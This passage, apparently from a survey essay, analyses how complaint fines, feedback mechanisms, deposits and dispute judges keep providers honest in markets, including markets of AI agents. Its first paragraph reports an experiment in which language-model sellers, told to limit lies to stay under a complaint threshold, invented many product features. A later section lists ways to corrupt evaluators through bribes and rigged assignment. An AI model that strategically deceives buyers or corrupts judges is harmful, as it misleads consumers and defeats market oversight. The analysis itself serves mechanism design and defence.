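A seller can also limit its lies so that its complaint rate stays at τ. Yang and colleagues calculate that a seller that did this perfectly would cause little harm, 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. The figure rises to 0.088 if only 30 percent of misled buyers complain. Models instructed to try this misjudged the limit, invented 47 to 77 percent of the features they added, and lost their reputations. The sellers could not open new accounts, so the experiment did not test whitewashing.

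An operator with unreliable evidence does not necessarily need a record, however. Suppose it charges a fixed fine F for every complaint, and that 60 percent of cheated consumers complain but only 5 percent of satisfied ones. With the earlier profits of 1 and 3, honesty pays at least as well if

F × (0.60 − 0.05) ≥ 3 − 1

or F ≥ 3.64. An honest provider then pays an average of 0.18 per service because of mistaken complaints. The operator can return 0.18 to the provider on every service, good or bad, without weakening the deterrent. No score enters the calculation, so alternation gains nothing. The weak point is that consumers must not complain strategically.

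### Getting truthful complaints

*Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (Jurca and Faltings, 2007) describes a mechanism for clients who keep returning to the same provider. After each service, the provider knows whether something went wrong, and it can admit a failure and refund the client without penalty. If it claims success and the client contradicts it, one of them must be lying. The mechanism cannot identify the liar, so it penalises both, with a small fine for the client and a larger loss for the provider.

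Jurca and Faltings illustrate this with pizza delivery. A delivered pizza costs 1, and a hot one is worth 2 to the customer, who could get one at a restaurant for 1.20. Prompt delivery costs the provider 0.80 and succeeds 99 percent of the time. In the best outcome, the provider always tries to be on time and refunds the occasional late pizza, and a customer who gets a late pizza without a refund never orders again. They calculate that customers have to order at least once every six weeks for the threat of losing them to work.

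The fine for complaining can also keep customers quiet, which lets the provider deliver some pizzas late on purpose, but not often. A customer gains 1 from a hot pizza and loses 1 on a late, cold one, so if a share s arrives cold, the average gain is 1 − 2s per pizza. Going to the restaurant instead gives a gain of 0.80, so the customer leaves once s is above 10 percent. At least 90 percent of the recorded reports are therefore true.

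Customers who complain despite the fine get better service. In one calculation, each complaint costs the provider 2.5, and a customer orders about 20 times. The provider knowingly delivers a late pizza to a persistent complainer at most once if it believes that 40 percent of customers always report truthfully, and at most three times if it believes that only 20 percent do.

A malicious customer might report hot pizzas as cold. The provider can defend itself by making no effort for this customer and refunding the money, which leaves nothing to complain about. The provider earns 0.19 on average from an honest delivery and loses 2.5 per complaint, so it gains from serving a customer properly only if fewer than 7.6 percent of deliveries lead to a false complaint.

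The mechanism can use several kinds of loss to the provider. Exclusion from the market and lower prices on later sales both depend on future business. Jurca and Faltings also describe a licence that the provider buys in advance. Each bad report destroys part of it, and the provider can sell what is left when it leaves. A whitewasher who sells a damaged licence and buys a new one pays exactly the value of the damage, so it gains nothing.

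Jurca and Faltings acknowledge that most retail customers do not deal with the same seller repeatedly, and that malicious customers could keep changing their identities. Their mechanism also needs an authority that can supervise payments and impose fines.

### Proof, judges and the cost of deposits

Many services are hard to judge even after they are delivered. A patient may never learn whether a treatment was necessary, and in Yang and colleagues' market only the seller knows which claims are true. When bad service is hard to prove, p is small, so the condition p × D ≥ g − m requires a large deposit. If consumers can prove only one bad service in twenty, the deposit has to be at least 20 times the extra profit from cheating.

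A deposit also protects consumers only when service is worse than the provider promised. A CA consumer that has lowered its request to the worst quality level could claim nothing, because any service meets that standard.

The person or program that decides disputed cases can also be dishonest. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between AI agents, lists four ways to corrupt the evaluators that release escrowed money. A provider can bribe an evaluator, flood the pool of evaluators with false identities, secretly run the evaluator itself, or manipulate the assignment so that an accomplice gets the case. The remedies include requiring deposits from evaluators, selecting committees at random and checking for unusual approval rates.

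The evaluators' deposits may have to be large. A provider that cheats on a $100 job and has deposited another $100 will lose $200 if the evaluator rules against it, so it can offer a bribe of almost $200. If one bribed verdict in ten is detected, the evaluator must stand to lose more than $2,000 to be deterred. Choosing evaluators by their record instead would bring back the original problem, because an evaluator could judge small cases honestly and sell its verdict in a large one.

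Like the bonds discussed earlier, deposits require money from honest newcomers. At $100 per job, a provider with $500 can work on only five jobs at a time, however good it is. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, warn that high deposits favour wealthy participants and could concentrate the market. They recommend small deposits for low-risk tasks and larger ones for tasks that could do more damage. Varying deposits this way does not make reputation valuable again, because the amount depends on the task rather than the provider's reputation.

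Deposits also give consumers a reason to complain falsely. *Diagon* (2026), a simulated labour market for AI agents, includes a "false-dispute rate", the share of objectively approved work for which the provider receives less than 95 percent of the winning price.

In Lei and colleagues' market, false challenges never succeed because the platform knows the true quality. If a judge wrongly upheld a share e of them, a buyer would gain 8e − 1 on average by challenging an honest seller, so buyers would profit from challenging every warranted high-quality sale once e exceeded one in eight.

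Requiring the consumer to post a matching bond, as in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, makes false complaints riskier. If the winner takes the loser's bond, a false complaint is profitable on average only if the judge is wrong more than half the time. But honest consumers must also put up the money, and they should complain only if the judge is likely to recognise bad service.

A rival who wants to drive a seller out of business may accept a loss. If the judge upholds 10 percent of false challenges and a challenge costs $1, each false challenge costs the rival 20 cents on average and the honest seller 80 cents.

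An attacker that wants to do damage may be willing to lose its deposit. Hu and Rong point out that deposits work poorly against such attackers, and that a penalty imposed afterwards cannot prevent a single catastrophic act.
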